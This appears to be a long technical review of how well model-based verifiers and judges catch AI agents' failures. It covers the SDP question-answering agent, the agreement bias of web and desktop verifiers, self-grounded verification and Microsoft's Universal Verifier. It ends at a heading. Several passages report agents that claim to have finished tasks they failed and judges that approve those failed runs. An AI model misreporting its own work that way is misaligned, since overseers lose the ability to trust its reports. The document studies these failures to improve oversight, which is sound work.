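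The program takes the finding's content words of four or more characters and counts how many appear in each paragraph collected so far. It sends the paragraph with the most matches to the same model. If the model confirms that paragraph, the program accepts the finding and corrects the title. Here the words "Marta", "Lindqvist", "directed", "Glass" and "Harbour" would lead it to the right paragraph.

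The program runs the same procedure after a correct rejection. Suppose the model had rejected the finding about Marsh because of the year. The 1994 passage contains all five words of that finding ("Daniel", "Marsh", "directed", "Glass", "Harbour") and the 1962 passage only three, so the program would rank the wrong film above the right one.

If the model is given the 1994 passage again, it will probably reject it again, since Jeong and colleagues run it with the randomness turned off. Marsh's biography is a more dangerous candidate because it might contain the same five words without a date. If the program ranks the biography first, the model gets a second passage that matches the finding but lacks the date that exposed the error.

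This happens because the program compares paragraphs with the finding, not with the sub-question. The year 1962 appears only in the sub-question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The fallback is good at finding the source of a statement, whether or not the statement is true.

Experiments on search results suggest that models are especially likely to accept passages that share many words with the query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models with human judges. Passages that were on topic but didn't answer the query counted as non-relevant. With a basic prompt, the passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected. The published precision and acceptance figures imply that GPT-4o accepted about 15% of the non-relevant passages, and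 GPT-4 about 35%.

These rates are per passage, and GPT-4o is the model Jeong and colleagues used for their question-answering results. The tasks differ, so 15% is not an estimate of SDP's false acceptance rate. But if false acceptance rises with word overlap, a fallback that selects passages with high overlap will give the model a harder mix than an ordinary search would.

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer automatic graders can make similar mistakes. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) lists passages with large grading errors, including one in which the query words appear as the meaning of a first name. A trained classifier in the same comparison was at least two grades off on 17.0% of passages, mostly because it gave high grades to passages that human judges had marked irrelevant. Small grading programs made the opposite error and missed relevant passages.

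### How often models miss the wrong subject

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent measurement of the wrong-film error. It pairs questions with true statements about a different entity, time or place. One question is about the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, which was 2,091. The misleading passage correctly gives the population of Adams Township in Coshocton County, which was 790.

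The team asked six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whether each passage applied to its question. All six recognised all 200 correct passages, but they also accepted 401 of the 1,200 misleading ones, a false acceptance rate of 33% per passage. Testing the models only on correct passages would have revealed none of these errors.

The rate varied widely between models and didn't fall steadily with size. Gemma-3-12B accepted 3% of the misleading passages and Qwen3-14B accepted 10.5%, but the larger Qwen3-32B accepted 54.5%. The Qwen3 models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and none of the six models tested is close to the current frontier. On the other hand, each passage was a short claim that named its subject, which is easier to check than a long web page.

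Wang and colleagues also tested models on these passages, using only questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage. When given only the misleading passage, models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases overall and 73.6% of cases where two entities shared a name. When the correct passage was also included, these figures dropped to 0.9% and 4.9%.

This suggests a simple improvement to the hop check, which gives the model one cited paragraph at a time. If the verifier were given the passages for both films together, it might detect that the years differ. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment measured question answering rather than verification. The change would also help only if the search had found the right passage.

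Stricter instructions are a less attractive remedy. When Wang and colleagues told models to use only passages that applied to the question, the misleading passages caused about half as many wrong answers, but the share of correct answers when both passages were available fell from 98.8% to 93.8%.

Missing support seems harder to recognise than a contradiction. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a test on claims about court decisions, the model GLM-4.7 wrongly reported support for 1.18% of claims that the decision contradicted and 9.55% of claims that the decision didn't address. The 1994 passage is one of the harder cases, because it doesn't contradict the claim that Marsh directed the 1962 film.

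### What the 79% and 60% measure

Jeong and colleagues found that when the goal was certified, the final answer was correct in 79% of cases on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. When the software had to force a final answer, precision dropped to 41% on HotpotQA and 19% on MuSiQue. All four figures measure whole runs rather than individual hops.

Neither the text nor the chart caption states what the 79% is a share of. It could be the share of certified runs that had the right answer, which is certificate precision for the goal. Or it could be the share of all runs in which the verdict matched the outcome, which would also count uncertified wrong answers as agreement.

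The published scores fit the certificate-precision interpretation better. SDP gave exactly the right answer to 58.3% of HotpotQA questions. If every run ended in either a certified goal or a forced answer, 58.3% is a weighted average of 79% and 41%, with about 46% of runs certified. The other interpretation fails under the same assumption, because no division of the runs gives both 58.3% correct answers and 79% agreement. This calculation also assumes that the audit used the same runs and scoring as the published results, which Jeong and colleagues don't specify.

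If the figures are precisions, about one in five certified goals on HotpotQA and two in five on MuSiQue were false. On that assumption, SDP would have certified the goal in roughly 23% of the HotpotQA runs with wrong answers and 37% of those on MuSiQue.

The final certificate adds little independent checking. On HotpotQA, a program rejects answers such as "unknown" or "cannot determine", then certifies the answer and the goal together. On MuSiQue, it also rejects answers that are too long, repeat something from the question or have the wrong type, such as a non-number for a "when" question. A model then checks that the answer is consistent with the certified hops. "Leeds" would pass all of these checks, including the last, because one of the certified hops names the wrong director.

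Jeong and colleagues calculate that if SDP accepted every finding, its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, would fall from 67.2 to 16.2 on HotpotQA. They got this number by multiplying the original score by the share of certified steps that had passed on the first attempt, without rerunning the agent. This method treats every rejected first attempt as a real error, so a verifier that wrongly rejected good findings would look more valuable.

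### From runs to hops

The audit results can be converted into a rate per hop by assuming that an answer is right exactly when every certified hop is true, and that hops fail independently. If 79% of two-hop answers are right, then √0.79, or about 89%, of certified hops are true. If 60% of three-hop answers are right, the rate is the cube root of 0.60, or about 84%. These rates are only illustrative. About half of MuSiQue's validation questions have two hops, and for those the same 60% would imply 77%.

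The first assumption fails in both directions. A run can reach the right answer through a false hop. Trivedi and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question that asks for the satirical novel that made the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. Only one person in the supplied passages is best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can find the title without identifying the writer. Trivedi and colleagues filtered out questions with such shortcuts when they built MuSiQue, but some remain.

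A run can also reach a wrong answer even when every hop is correct. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a model had to decide which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly found that *Moonstruck*'s director was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s in 1960, and concluded that *Moonstruck*'s director was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

Neither case is rare. Chu and colleagues had people label every reasoning step in 2,598 responses to questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a third dataset. Of the 484 wrong answers, 132 came from responses whose steps were all sound. Their counts also imply that at least 187 of the 2,114 correct answers, about 9%, involved an unsound step. The models in this study received all the passages at once and had no verifier, so the proportions could differ for SDP. But the correctness of the final answer is an unreliable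 label for individual hops.

Support alone was a weak test in the same study. The team used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, to calculate what fraction of each response's statements the passages supported. They set a threshold on that fraction that flagged at most 5% of fully reliable responses. At that threshold, the method flagged 40.8% of responses with an unsound step, and only 9.8% of those in which every step was sound but the reasoning was aimed at the wrong target.

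A separate judge, based on the same model, saw the question and the reasoning but none of the passages. It caught 66.7% of the wrong-target responses. With only 51 such responses, the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is large. In the film example, such a judge could notice that the question is about 1962 but the year never appears in the reasoning.

Jeong and colleagues do not report an error rate per hop. Measuring one would require labeling each certified finding as true or false for its sub-question. This is easier with both datasets than it would be on a website, because HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences and MuSiQue includes the answer to each sub-question.

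### When the right passage never arrives

Jeong and colleagues trace about 76% of SDP's MuSiQue failures to retrieval. The search doesn't find the necessary passage, the verifier correctly rejects each unsupported finding, and the agent runs out of attempts.

The 76% figure is hard to reconcile with the rough estimate that SDP certified the goal in 37% of the MuSiQue runs that gave wrong answers. If 76% of failures ended in repeated rejection, at most 24% could have ended with a false certificate. "Failures" may mean only runs that stalled, in which case the 76% excludes certified wrong answers. Alternatively, some runs may have lacked the right passage and ended with the verifier accepting a look-alike. This is plausible because models in *MisleadQA* were far easier to mislead when the correct passage was missing.

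The distinction affects how much a better search engine would help. Jeong and colleagues used BM25, a standard method that ranks text by matching words, and suggest replacing it with a learned retriever. This should help in runs where the agent never saw the right passage. However, *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that reranking search results by relevance also brought up irrelevant passages that were more likely to mislead a model.

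*The Distracting Effect* also found that the same passages tended to distract different models. Having a second model judge SDP's findings, instead of the model that wrote them, would therefore protect less than it seems to if the 1994 film misled both.

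## Approval of flawed runs on websites, desktops and robots

The passages in HotpotQA are a few sentences long. An agent that shops on a website or edits files on a desktop leaves a longer record, mostly screenshots, and the verifier has to find the evidence in it. Andrade and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested how well multimodal models, which take images as well as text, judge such records. The models approved many runs that had failed, a tendency the team calls *agreement bias*.

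The main measurements used about 1,300 runs from two sets of tasks, VisualWebArena (910 tasks on a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum) and OSWorld (369 desktop tasks). A web agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of the web tasks. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, completed 22% of the desktop tasks. The team deliberately built a strong web agent because weak agents get stuck in loops or end on error pages, and these runs are so easy to reject that they make a verifier look better than it is.

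For each run, the verifier received the task, the screenshots and the actions, but not the agent's reasoning. It answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as acceptance. The reference verdicts came from the benchmarks' own scripts, which can read the internal state of the website or computer. Andrade and colleagues compared the original VisualWebArena scripts with human labels and found that they passed only 58% of successful runs. The team fixed parsing bugs, wrong annotations and requirements missing from the task descriptions. The corrected scripts passed 92% of successful runs and no failed ones.

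If the scripts missed the same share of successes in the main experiment, about 8% of the web runs labelled as failures had succeeded, and a verifier was right to accept them. These runs are far too few to explain the error rates below.

### High recall and missed failures

| Model | Successful runs accepted (true positive rate) | Failed runs rejected (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% |
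| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% |

These rates are for whole runs. The true positive rate, or recall, equals 1 − *r*, and the true negative rate equals 1 − *a*. The false acceptance rate was therefore 36% for GPT-4.1 and 22% for GPT-5 across both sets of tasks, which the table combines. On the web tasks alone, it was 48% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for GPT-5.

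Recall measures only the share of successful runs that a verifier accepts, so a verifier that accepts every run has a recall of 100%. On the desktop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 97% but a true negative rate of 63%. Out of 1,000 such runs, 220 would be successes, and the model would accept 213 of them. It would also accept 289 of the 780 failures, so more than half of the runs it approved would be failures. Its accuracy was 71%, lower than the 78% it would have scored by rejecting every run.

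The error rate again depended on the kind of failure. Across three models, the verifiers rejected 89% of failed desktop runs longer than 30 steps, but only 41% of those with ten steps or fewer. The short failures looked more like competent work, while in the long runs the agent had usually strayed from the task and was opening irrelevant applications or deleting files.

### The cheapest deodorant

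One VisualWebArena task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for "deodorant killer", added the first result to the cart and stopped without comparing prices or completing the purchase. The verifier accepted the run, and its explanation described the item as the cheapest, although nothing in the run established that.

The cart page alone can't confirm the condition "the cheapest matching deodorant is in the cart". It can show that a deodorant is there and what it costs, but it doesn't list the other products in the category. The page matches the condition only superficially, and a per-step verifier would have the same problem if the agent wrote this as a single condition. It would be safer to certify an earlier condition first, such as "the list shows every matching deodorant, sorted from the lowest price". The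 verifier would then only need to check that the first item on that list is the one in the cart.

A verifier can also make this mistake after noticing that evidence is missing. In a similar task, the agent had to buy the cheapest red blanket. A verifier with instructions written for web benchmarks stated that the agent's closing claim was misleading because the agent hadn't compared prices. It still marked the run as a success because there was a red blanket in the cart.

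Some unsupported approvals don't appear in the error rates. In one run, the agent had to find the location given in a classified ad, and it answered before opening any page. The answer happened to match the reference, so the script counted the run as a success. The verifier also accepted it, citing a product page the agent had never visited. The approval counts as correct, but a verifier that approves answers without evidence will also approve wrong ones.

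### Voting, longer reasoning and other models

Asking the model several times and taking the most common verdict improves accuracy if each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a single sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time.

The 48% is an average over runs, and voting affects individual runs differently. Suppose the chance of a correct verdict on one failed run is 30%. If the samples are independent, a majority of nine votes will be correct only about 10% of the time. If the chance is 70% on another failed run, the majority will be correct about 90% of the time. Voting makes the verdicts more consistent, including the wrong ones, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out. This fits the measurements, in which sampling eight verdicts per run changed the share of failed runs that the verifier rejected from 47% to 48% on the web tasks and from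 63% to 62% on the desktop tasks.

A vote also discards any disagreement between the verdicts. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of models that judge computer-use agents from the final screen, suggests treating disagreement between models as a sign that the verifier may need more evidence.

Longer reasoning was more useful, raising the true negative rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 47% to 55% on the web tasks and from 63% to 73% on the desktop tasks. The verifier still accepted 45% of failed web runs. Giving it a web search tool didn't help. A benchmark-specific rubric raised the true negative rate to 53% but lowered recall from 90% to 83%.

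When Andrade and colleagues removed the "partial success" option, the true negative rate on the web tasks also fell, from 47% to 36%. The verifier can use that option for doubtful runs, and the scoring treats it as a rejection. Rewording and reordering the options did not remove the bias toward approval. Across 28 scoring templates, the verifier labeled an average of 70% of runs successful, compared with 57% under the reference scripts.

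Verifiers from other model families, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, also approved too many runs by the Gemini-based agent, so the bias can't simply be a preference for a model's own work. The relative strength of the verifier and the agent mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of the failed runs by an agent based on the same model, and 63% of those by an agent based on GPT-4o, which completed fewer tasks. The weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected only 28% of the failed runs by the Gemini 2.5 agent. A team that upgrades its agent but keeps its old verifier should therefore expect *a* to rise.

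### Possible causes

Andrade and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why models approve flawed runs. The first concerns how models retrieve what they learned in pretraining. Earlier research found that a model can store a fact but fail to retrieve it when the prompt frames the question unhelpfully. For example, a model asked how to buy the cheapest deodorant will answer that you should sort by price, but it may not apply that knowledge when judging a run in which the agent never did so. The second hypothesis is that training on human ratings may teach a model to produce what pleases raters instead of what is true.

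The team didn't retrain any models, so it couldn't test either hypothesis directly. Its prompt experiments, described below, fit the first better, because changing how the model retrieves its knowledge removed much of the bias.

Other work suggests that judges may approve flawed runs because of signs of completion. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished when the task has failed. On a set of customer-service tasks, model judges were poor at detecting this, with an AUROC of at most 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they seemed to rely on confident closing language. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled runs from websites, phones and desktops. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots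 the judge received changed only 5–7%, no more than repeating the same request with some randomness.

The agent's account of its own work can't fully explain why verifiers approve flawed runs, because those that approved the deodorant run never received the agent's reasoning, though they had access to any closing answer it gave. An orderly sequence of screenshots and clicks may be enough to suggest success.

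### Self-grounded verification

Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, *self-grounded verification*. It splits the judgement into two calls:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually complete such a task. It has no access to what the agent did next.
2. The model receives the task, the full run and its own description, and then gives a verdict. The prompt warns that parts of the description may not apply to this case.

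In the notation of conditional probability, an ordinary verifier samples its verdict from

P(verdict | task, run)

whereas self-grounded verification first samples a description *k* and then uses it:

*k* from P(description | task, first screenshot)

verdict from P(verdict | task, run, *k*)

For the deodorant task, the description included sorting by price, checking the packaging and proceeding to checkout. The second call returned "partial success", which counts as a rejection, because the agent had neither sorted the results nor checked the packaging. The explanation didn't mention that the agent had also failed to proceed to checkout.

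Most of the improvement seems to come from writing the description and the verdict in separate calls. The ordinary verifier rejected 47% of failed web runs. Writing both in a single response gave 49%, apparently because the model adapted its description to the run. Splitting the same task into two calls raised the rate to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. A description from a weaker model worked almost as well, at 69%, and combining descriptions from three model families gave 76%.

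Jeong and colleagues' SDP agent already writes a condition before it acts, which resembles the first call. But its conditions specify what should be true, such as "the cheapest deodorant is in the cart", without specifying what evidence would prove it. A per-step system could have the agent also write, before it acts, what the next page must show. None of the studies discussed here measured whether this lowers *a* for single steps.

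Self-grounded verification raised the true negative rate by 8 to 25 percentage points in the 14 model configurations tested. GPT-4.1 mini gained the most, going from 40% to 65%. GPT-4.1 went from 64% to 78% and GPT-5 from 78% to 87%. Recall fell in all configurations but one, by up to six points. Some of that loss comes from lenient reference scripts. In one run, the agent bought the first canvas print it found without checking that it was the cheapest, and the script accepted the run. The new verifier reasonably rejected it, but this counted as an error.

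Self-grounded verification accepts fewer successes in exchange for fewer failures, and the trade is usually worth making. On 1,000 web runs, the measured rates imply that the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash verifier would accept 423 successes and 281 failures. With self-grounded verification, it would accept 395 successes and 154 failures. Certificate precision for whole runs would rise from 60% to 72%, but more than a quarter of certificates would still be false. Many of the remaining errors were visual. In one case, both the agent and the verifier miscounted the objects in a picture.

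### Supervising an agent as it works

A verifier that runs during a task can send the agent back to correct its mistakes. On VisualWebArena, the verifier judged the run whenever the agent tried to stop, and gave written feedback if it considered the task unfinished. These are the task completion rates:

| | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 22% |
| With the ordinary verifier | 46% | 24% |
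| With self-grounded verification | 54% | 27% |

The ordinary verifier hardly helped because it approved flawed work in 30% of the web tasks, so the agent stopped without being corrected. Self-grounded verification improved the outcome in 10% of tasks. It also wrongly rejected finished work in 7.4%, but most of those rejections did no harm because the agent made extra checks and finished anyway. Only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure. In one of these, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the verifier required the cheapest item across both states and the agent ran out of steps.

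However, the agent used 2.2 times as many tokens (units of text) with self-grounded verification as it did alone, compared with 1.5 times with the ordinary verifier.

The table's OSWorld results use a check every five steps, the closest these desktop and web experiments come to per-step verification. The agent completed 26.5% of tasks with these checks and 24.9% when it was checked only as it tried to stop. Early checks should help because some desktop actions, such as deleting a file, are hard to undo, but the difference is only about six of 369 tasks. Completion rates also don't measure how often the intermediate verdicts were right.

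Andrade and colleagues also had the agent retry tasks after reflecting on the verifier's verdict. Perfect verdicts from the reference scripts raised the completion rate by up to 21 points after three rounds. Self-grounded verification raised it by up to 10.4 points, about half as much, and with the ordinary verifier the agent soon stopped improving.

The robot experiment used a simulated arm that had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a wrench on it. The verifier checked the scene every 20 time steps and could make the arm replan its movements. In the self-grounded version, the model first predicted what the scene should look like at that moment, then compared the prediction with the image. The arm completed both parts in 24% of attempts without a verifier, 16% with the ordinary verifier and 32% with self-grounded verification.

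The team attributes the drop to agreement bias. The ordinary verifier helped the arm complete at least one part more often, but then triggered too few new plans for the arm to finish the other part. This is plausible, but each version made only 50 attempts. The three versions succeeded 12, 8 and 16 times, and differences of four could easily be chance.

### Models released in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025. Sun and colleagues provide the closest test of newer ones in *OSReward*, again for whole runs. They also selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones on which human annotators had disagreed:

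| Model | Successes accepted, all runs | Failures rejected, all runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures rejected, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that all judges share a leniency bias, because wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. Part of this imbalance arises because 57% of the runs had failed, which gave the judges more chances to accept wrongly than to reject wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted 11.1% of failed runs (*a*) and wrongly rejected 8.9% of successful ones (*r*) on the full set, and both rates were almost exactly 30% on the hard runs. By these rates, it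 does not clearly lean towards approval, but it is often wrong when a failure looks like a success. The cheaper models lean strongly towards approval even by this measure.

The remedies that had helped little with older models again helped little. Longer reasoning improved weak judges by a few points and the best ones hardly at all. A vote among the top three judges gained only about one point, because they tended to fail on the same runs. The team suggests prompting the judge to check completion explicitly, but left that for later work. The evidence for self-grounded verification comes from the original experiments, where GPT-5 gained much less than GPT-4.1 mini. An even stronger model may gain less still.

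Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested near misses more directly in *AgentHorizon*. People recorded themselves completing pairs of similar desktop tasks, and the team then swapped the instructions. Each swapped recording therefore shows someone competently completing a slightly different task from the one requested. When the instruction was removed, the model Qwen 3.6 27B judged 98.9% of the recordings successful, whether swapped or not, which suggests that the failures can't be detected from the recordings alone.

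On the harder part of this test, GPT-5.5 with a coding tool was too strict. It rejected 90.0% of the mismatched runs but accepted only 71.8% of the correct ones. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which received each run in a single request, was too lenient, accepting 95.2% of the correct runs but rejecting only 43.9% of the mismatched ones. The team chose the harder items by testing three open models, one of them also from the Qwen family, and keeping the items these models often misjudged. This probably makes Qwen's results look worse than they would on a random sample.

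In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) also found that two models tended to err in opposite directions on phone tasks, one being conservative and the other permissive. Agreement bias is therefore common but not universal, so a team that changes the model behind its verifier has to measure both error rates again.

Robot runs remain harder to judge. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts at physical tasks, mostly by real robots. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% accuracy over successes and failures. On assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts touch, no model exceeded 60%, where guessing gives 50%. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that went in. The models tended to treat ambiguous images as success, and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping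 the image to the relevant area raised the best model's score by about two points.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, includes one result for individual checkpoints rather than whole runs. A judge called Thea wrongly approved 6.7% of failed checkpoints and 13.3% of unfinished ones, and rejected no successful ones. The higher error rate on unfinished checkpoints would be a particular problem for a per-step verifier, which often has to judge while an action is still taking effect. The survey also describes a model that wrongly approved 26.1% of failures in a pick-and-place task. Tuning its instruction on three demonstrations cut that to zero on the same clips, but the model then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

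## The Universal Verifier and the human labels it is tested against

A script can check the result of a task on a copy of a website that researchers control, but rarely on the live web. Benchmarks for live websites therefore use a model as the judge, and researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. WebVoyager, a 2024 set of tasks on 15 websites, was an early example. Its evaluator used all the screenshots from a run and the agent's final answer to judge whether the task had succeeded. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a version of this evaluator based on GPT-4V agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks.

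Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued in *An Illusion of Progress?* that so many screenshots overload the model. Another method had the opposite fault of using only the final screenshot. Their judge, WebJudge, works in three steps. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as a restaurant's location and rating. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and discards those with low scores. Finally, it uses the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the run succeeded. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents tend to invent things in it.

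The same team created Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. WebJudge's verdicts on these tasks matched human judgments about 85% of the time. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, still ranks agents separately by automatic and human evaluation.

An agreement figure does not show how many failures a judge approves. AgentRewardBench (2025) tested judges on 1,302 expert-labelled runs from five benchmarks. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge approved had failed. Many of the failures were easy to spot. In 707 runs, the agent used up its step budget, and the experts labelled 94% of those runs as failures. By the published counts, accepting every run in which the agent stopped by itself, without looking at the screenshots, would wrongly accept 30% of failed runs and wrongly reject 12% of successful ones.

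### How the Universal Verifier judges a run

Microsoft Research released the Universal Verifier in April 2026, together with CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 human-labeled web runs. The verifier gives each run two results. The *outcome* is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process score*, from 0 to 1, grades how well the agent worked, so an agent stopped by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The published error rates for both results apply to whole runs.

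One task was to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The verifier judged the run in this order:

1. A model wrote the criteria from the task alone, without access to the run. The criteria were to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point where the agent would need the user's permission to continue.
2. It scored every screenshot against each criterion. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for purchasing it, and the last screenshot scored 0 and 10. The verifier kept only the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
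3. It extracted the evidence that each of these screenshots gave about the criterion.
4. It revised its scores. The initial scores relied only on the agent's text, but in this round the screenshots took precedence over the agent's claims. The agent lost a point for writing the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
5. It looked for side effects that the user hadn't requested, such as an extra item in the basket.
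6. It decided the outcome.

In early versions, a single call wrote and scored the criteria, and the model chose criteria that the agent could meet. Andrade and colleagues had a similar problem when a model described a good run and judged the real one in the same response.

Criteria can also require more than the user asked for. In one task, the user asked the agent to find a concert on Eventbrite and then look up songs by its artists on Spotify. An older version of the criteria also required a ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, and the run failed with 5 points out of 9. Without these extra criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

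The verifier has explicit rules for missing evidence. In one example, an agent had to name the highest-ranked hockey team in a conference but checked only one of its two divisions. The verifier counts this as a failure because the agent did not look at all the evidence it needed. The same rule would apply to the agent that bought a deodorant without comparing prices.

The process score doesn't penalise the agent twice for the same mistake. One agent had to find the member with the longest surname across two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. This is fair when grading the agent's work, but it would be a poor rule for certified states, because the agent would get credit for a correct fact about the wrong person, like the birthplace of the wrong film director in the HotpotQA example.

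During a task, an agent could likewise compare its own account of each step with the screenshot. But the Universal Verifier selects evidence from the whole run, including screenshots that a per-step verifier would not yet have. The full procedure also takes many model calls, 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

### Comparison with the older judges

The Microsoft team compared the Universal Verifier with the two older judges on both parts of CUAVerifierBench. In-house experts labelled 140 internal runs, and contractors from the company Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent. These are the error rates for whole-run outcomes:

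| Judge | Model | False acceptance, internal | False rejection, internal | False acceptance, Online-Mind2Web | False rejection, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

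The Universal Verifier has by far the lowest false acceptance rate on both sets, but it rejects almost a third of successful runs. That loss is acceptable when collecting successful runs as training data, but not when an agent repeats a purchase after each false rejection.

WebJudge's original version agreed with 64% of the Online-Mind2Web labels in this test, compared with about 85% in the test by Xue and colleagues. The tasks came from the same benchmark, but a different agent attempted them and different people labelled the runs.

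### Better design or a better model?

The Microsoft team attributes the improvement to the verifier's design rather than its model, because switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 made them stricter but not much better overall. On the internal runs, GPT-5.2 cut the WebVoyager judge's false acceptance rate from 45% to 10% but raised its false rejection rate from 24% to 44%.

The team also ran the Universal Verifier with other models, which allows a more direct comparison on the internal runs:

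| Model | Older judge: false acceptance / false rejection | Universal Verifier's design: false acceptance / false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager: 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge: 22% / 33% | 15% / 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager: 10% / 44%; WebJudge: 7% / 57% | 0% / 28% |

When both designs used the same model, the new one had lower rates of both errors in every comparison, so it makes better judgements. But with GPT-4o it still accepted 36% of failed runs. Changing only WebVoyager's design cut false acceptance by 9 percentage points, while changing only its model cut it by 35. The team's claim therefore holds for overall accuracy but not for the near-zero false acceptance rate, which also needed GPT-5.2. A newer model isn't always stricter. With GPT-5.4, the same design accepted 7% of failed runs and rejected 21% of successful ones.

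It is also unclear which part of the design helps most. The team credits its screenshot selection, but also estimates that better criteria accounted for about half of the gains during development. The judges also receive different information. WebVoyager's evaluator gets no list of actions, and WebJudge gets no closing answer. In one run, an agent had to report how much a model improved image captioning. The open page showed 2.8%, but the agent answered 6.2%. WebJudge could not have caught this mistake because the wrong number was in the closing answer.

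The internal experts also labelled runs by the guidelines on which the Universal Verifier was built. Under them, for example, a rounded price doesn't matter, but an unwanted warranty makes a purchase a failure. The older judges had no access to these guidelines, so some of their errors may be disagreements about what counts as success.

*Odysseys*, a set of 200 long web tasks by Jang, Koh and colleagues, provides independent evidence that separate criteria help. People labelled 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, and a judge that assessed each criterion separately matched their labels much better than Online-Mind2Web's judge, which assesses the run as a whole. The comparison may have favoured the per-criterion judge, because people had graded the same criteria.

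The scoring in *Odysseys* also comes closer to per-step verification. The judge receives the screenshot and action from each step together with one criterion, and the criterion counts as met if any step satisfies it. One false acceptance in a run of up to 100 steps is therefore enough to mark the criterion as met. A criterion such as "the tent is in the basket" would also still count as met if the agent later removed the tent.

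### The number of runs behind each rate

The Microsoft team doesn't state how many runs in each set had failed, but the published rates narrow it down. The false acceptance rates for the internal runs include 3.4%, 5.1% and 6.8%, which are 2, 3 and 4 out of 59. This implies 59 failures and 81 successes. The same reasoning gives about 89 failures and 17 successes on Online-Mind2Web.

The internal runs include 59 failures, so one extra false acceptance adds 1.7 percentage points to the false positive rate. The Universal Verifier's 1% is an average over three repetitions, or less than one error per repetition. Even zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. On Online-Mind2Web, an extra false acceptance adds 1.1 points to the false positive rate, but an extra false rejection adds 5.9 points to the false negative rate because there are few successes.

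These counts also give the Universal Verifier's precision, the share of accepted runs that were successes. On the internal runs, it was about 99%. On Online-Mind2Web, where Fara-7B rarely succeeded, the verifier accepted about 12 successes and 7 failures, so its precision was only about 62%.

Another weakness of the 1% rate is that it was measured on the internal set, which was also used to develop the verifier. The expert who designed the verifier went through 32 versions over three weeks, using agreement with that set's labels to guide the changes. The 8% rate on Online-Mind2Web is therefore a better guide to new runs.

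The team also had an AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, continue the expert's work, with a rule to undo any change that raised the false acceptance rate. The agent discarded one version because the number of wrongly accepted runs had reached two. The set contains so few failures that a single run can decide whether a change is kept. Chance also matters, because repeating the test with identical prompts gave noticeably different levels of agreement.

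### Labels that changed after people read the verdict

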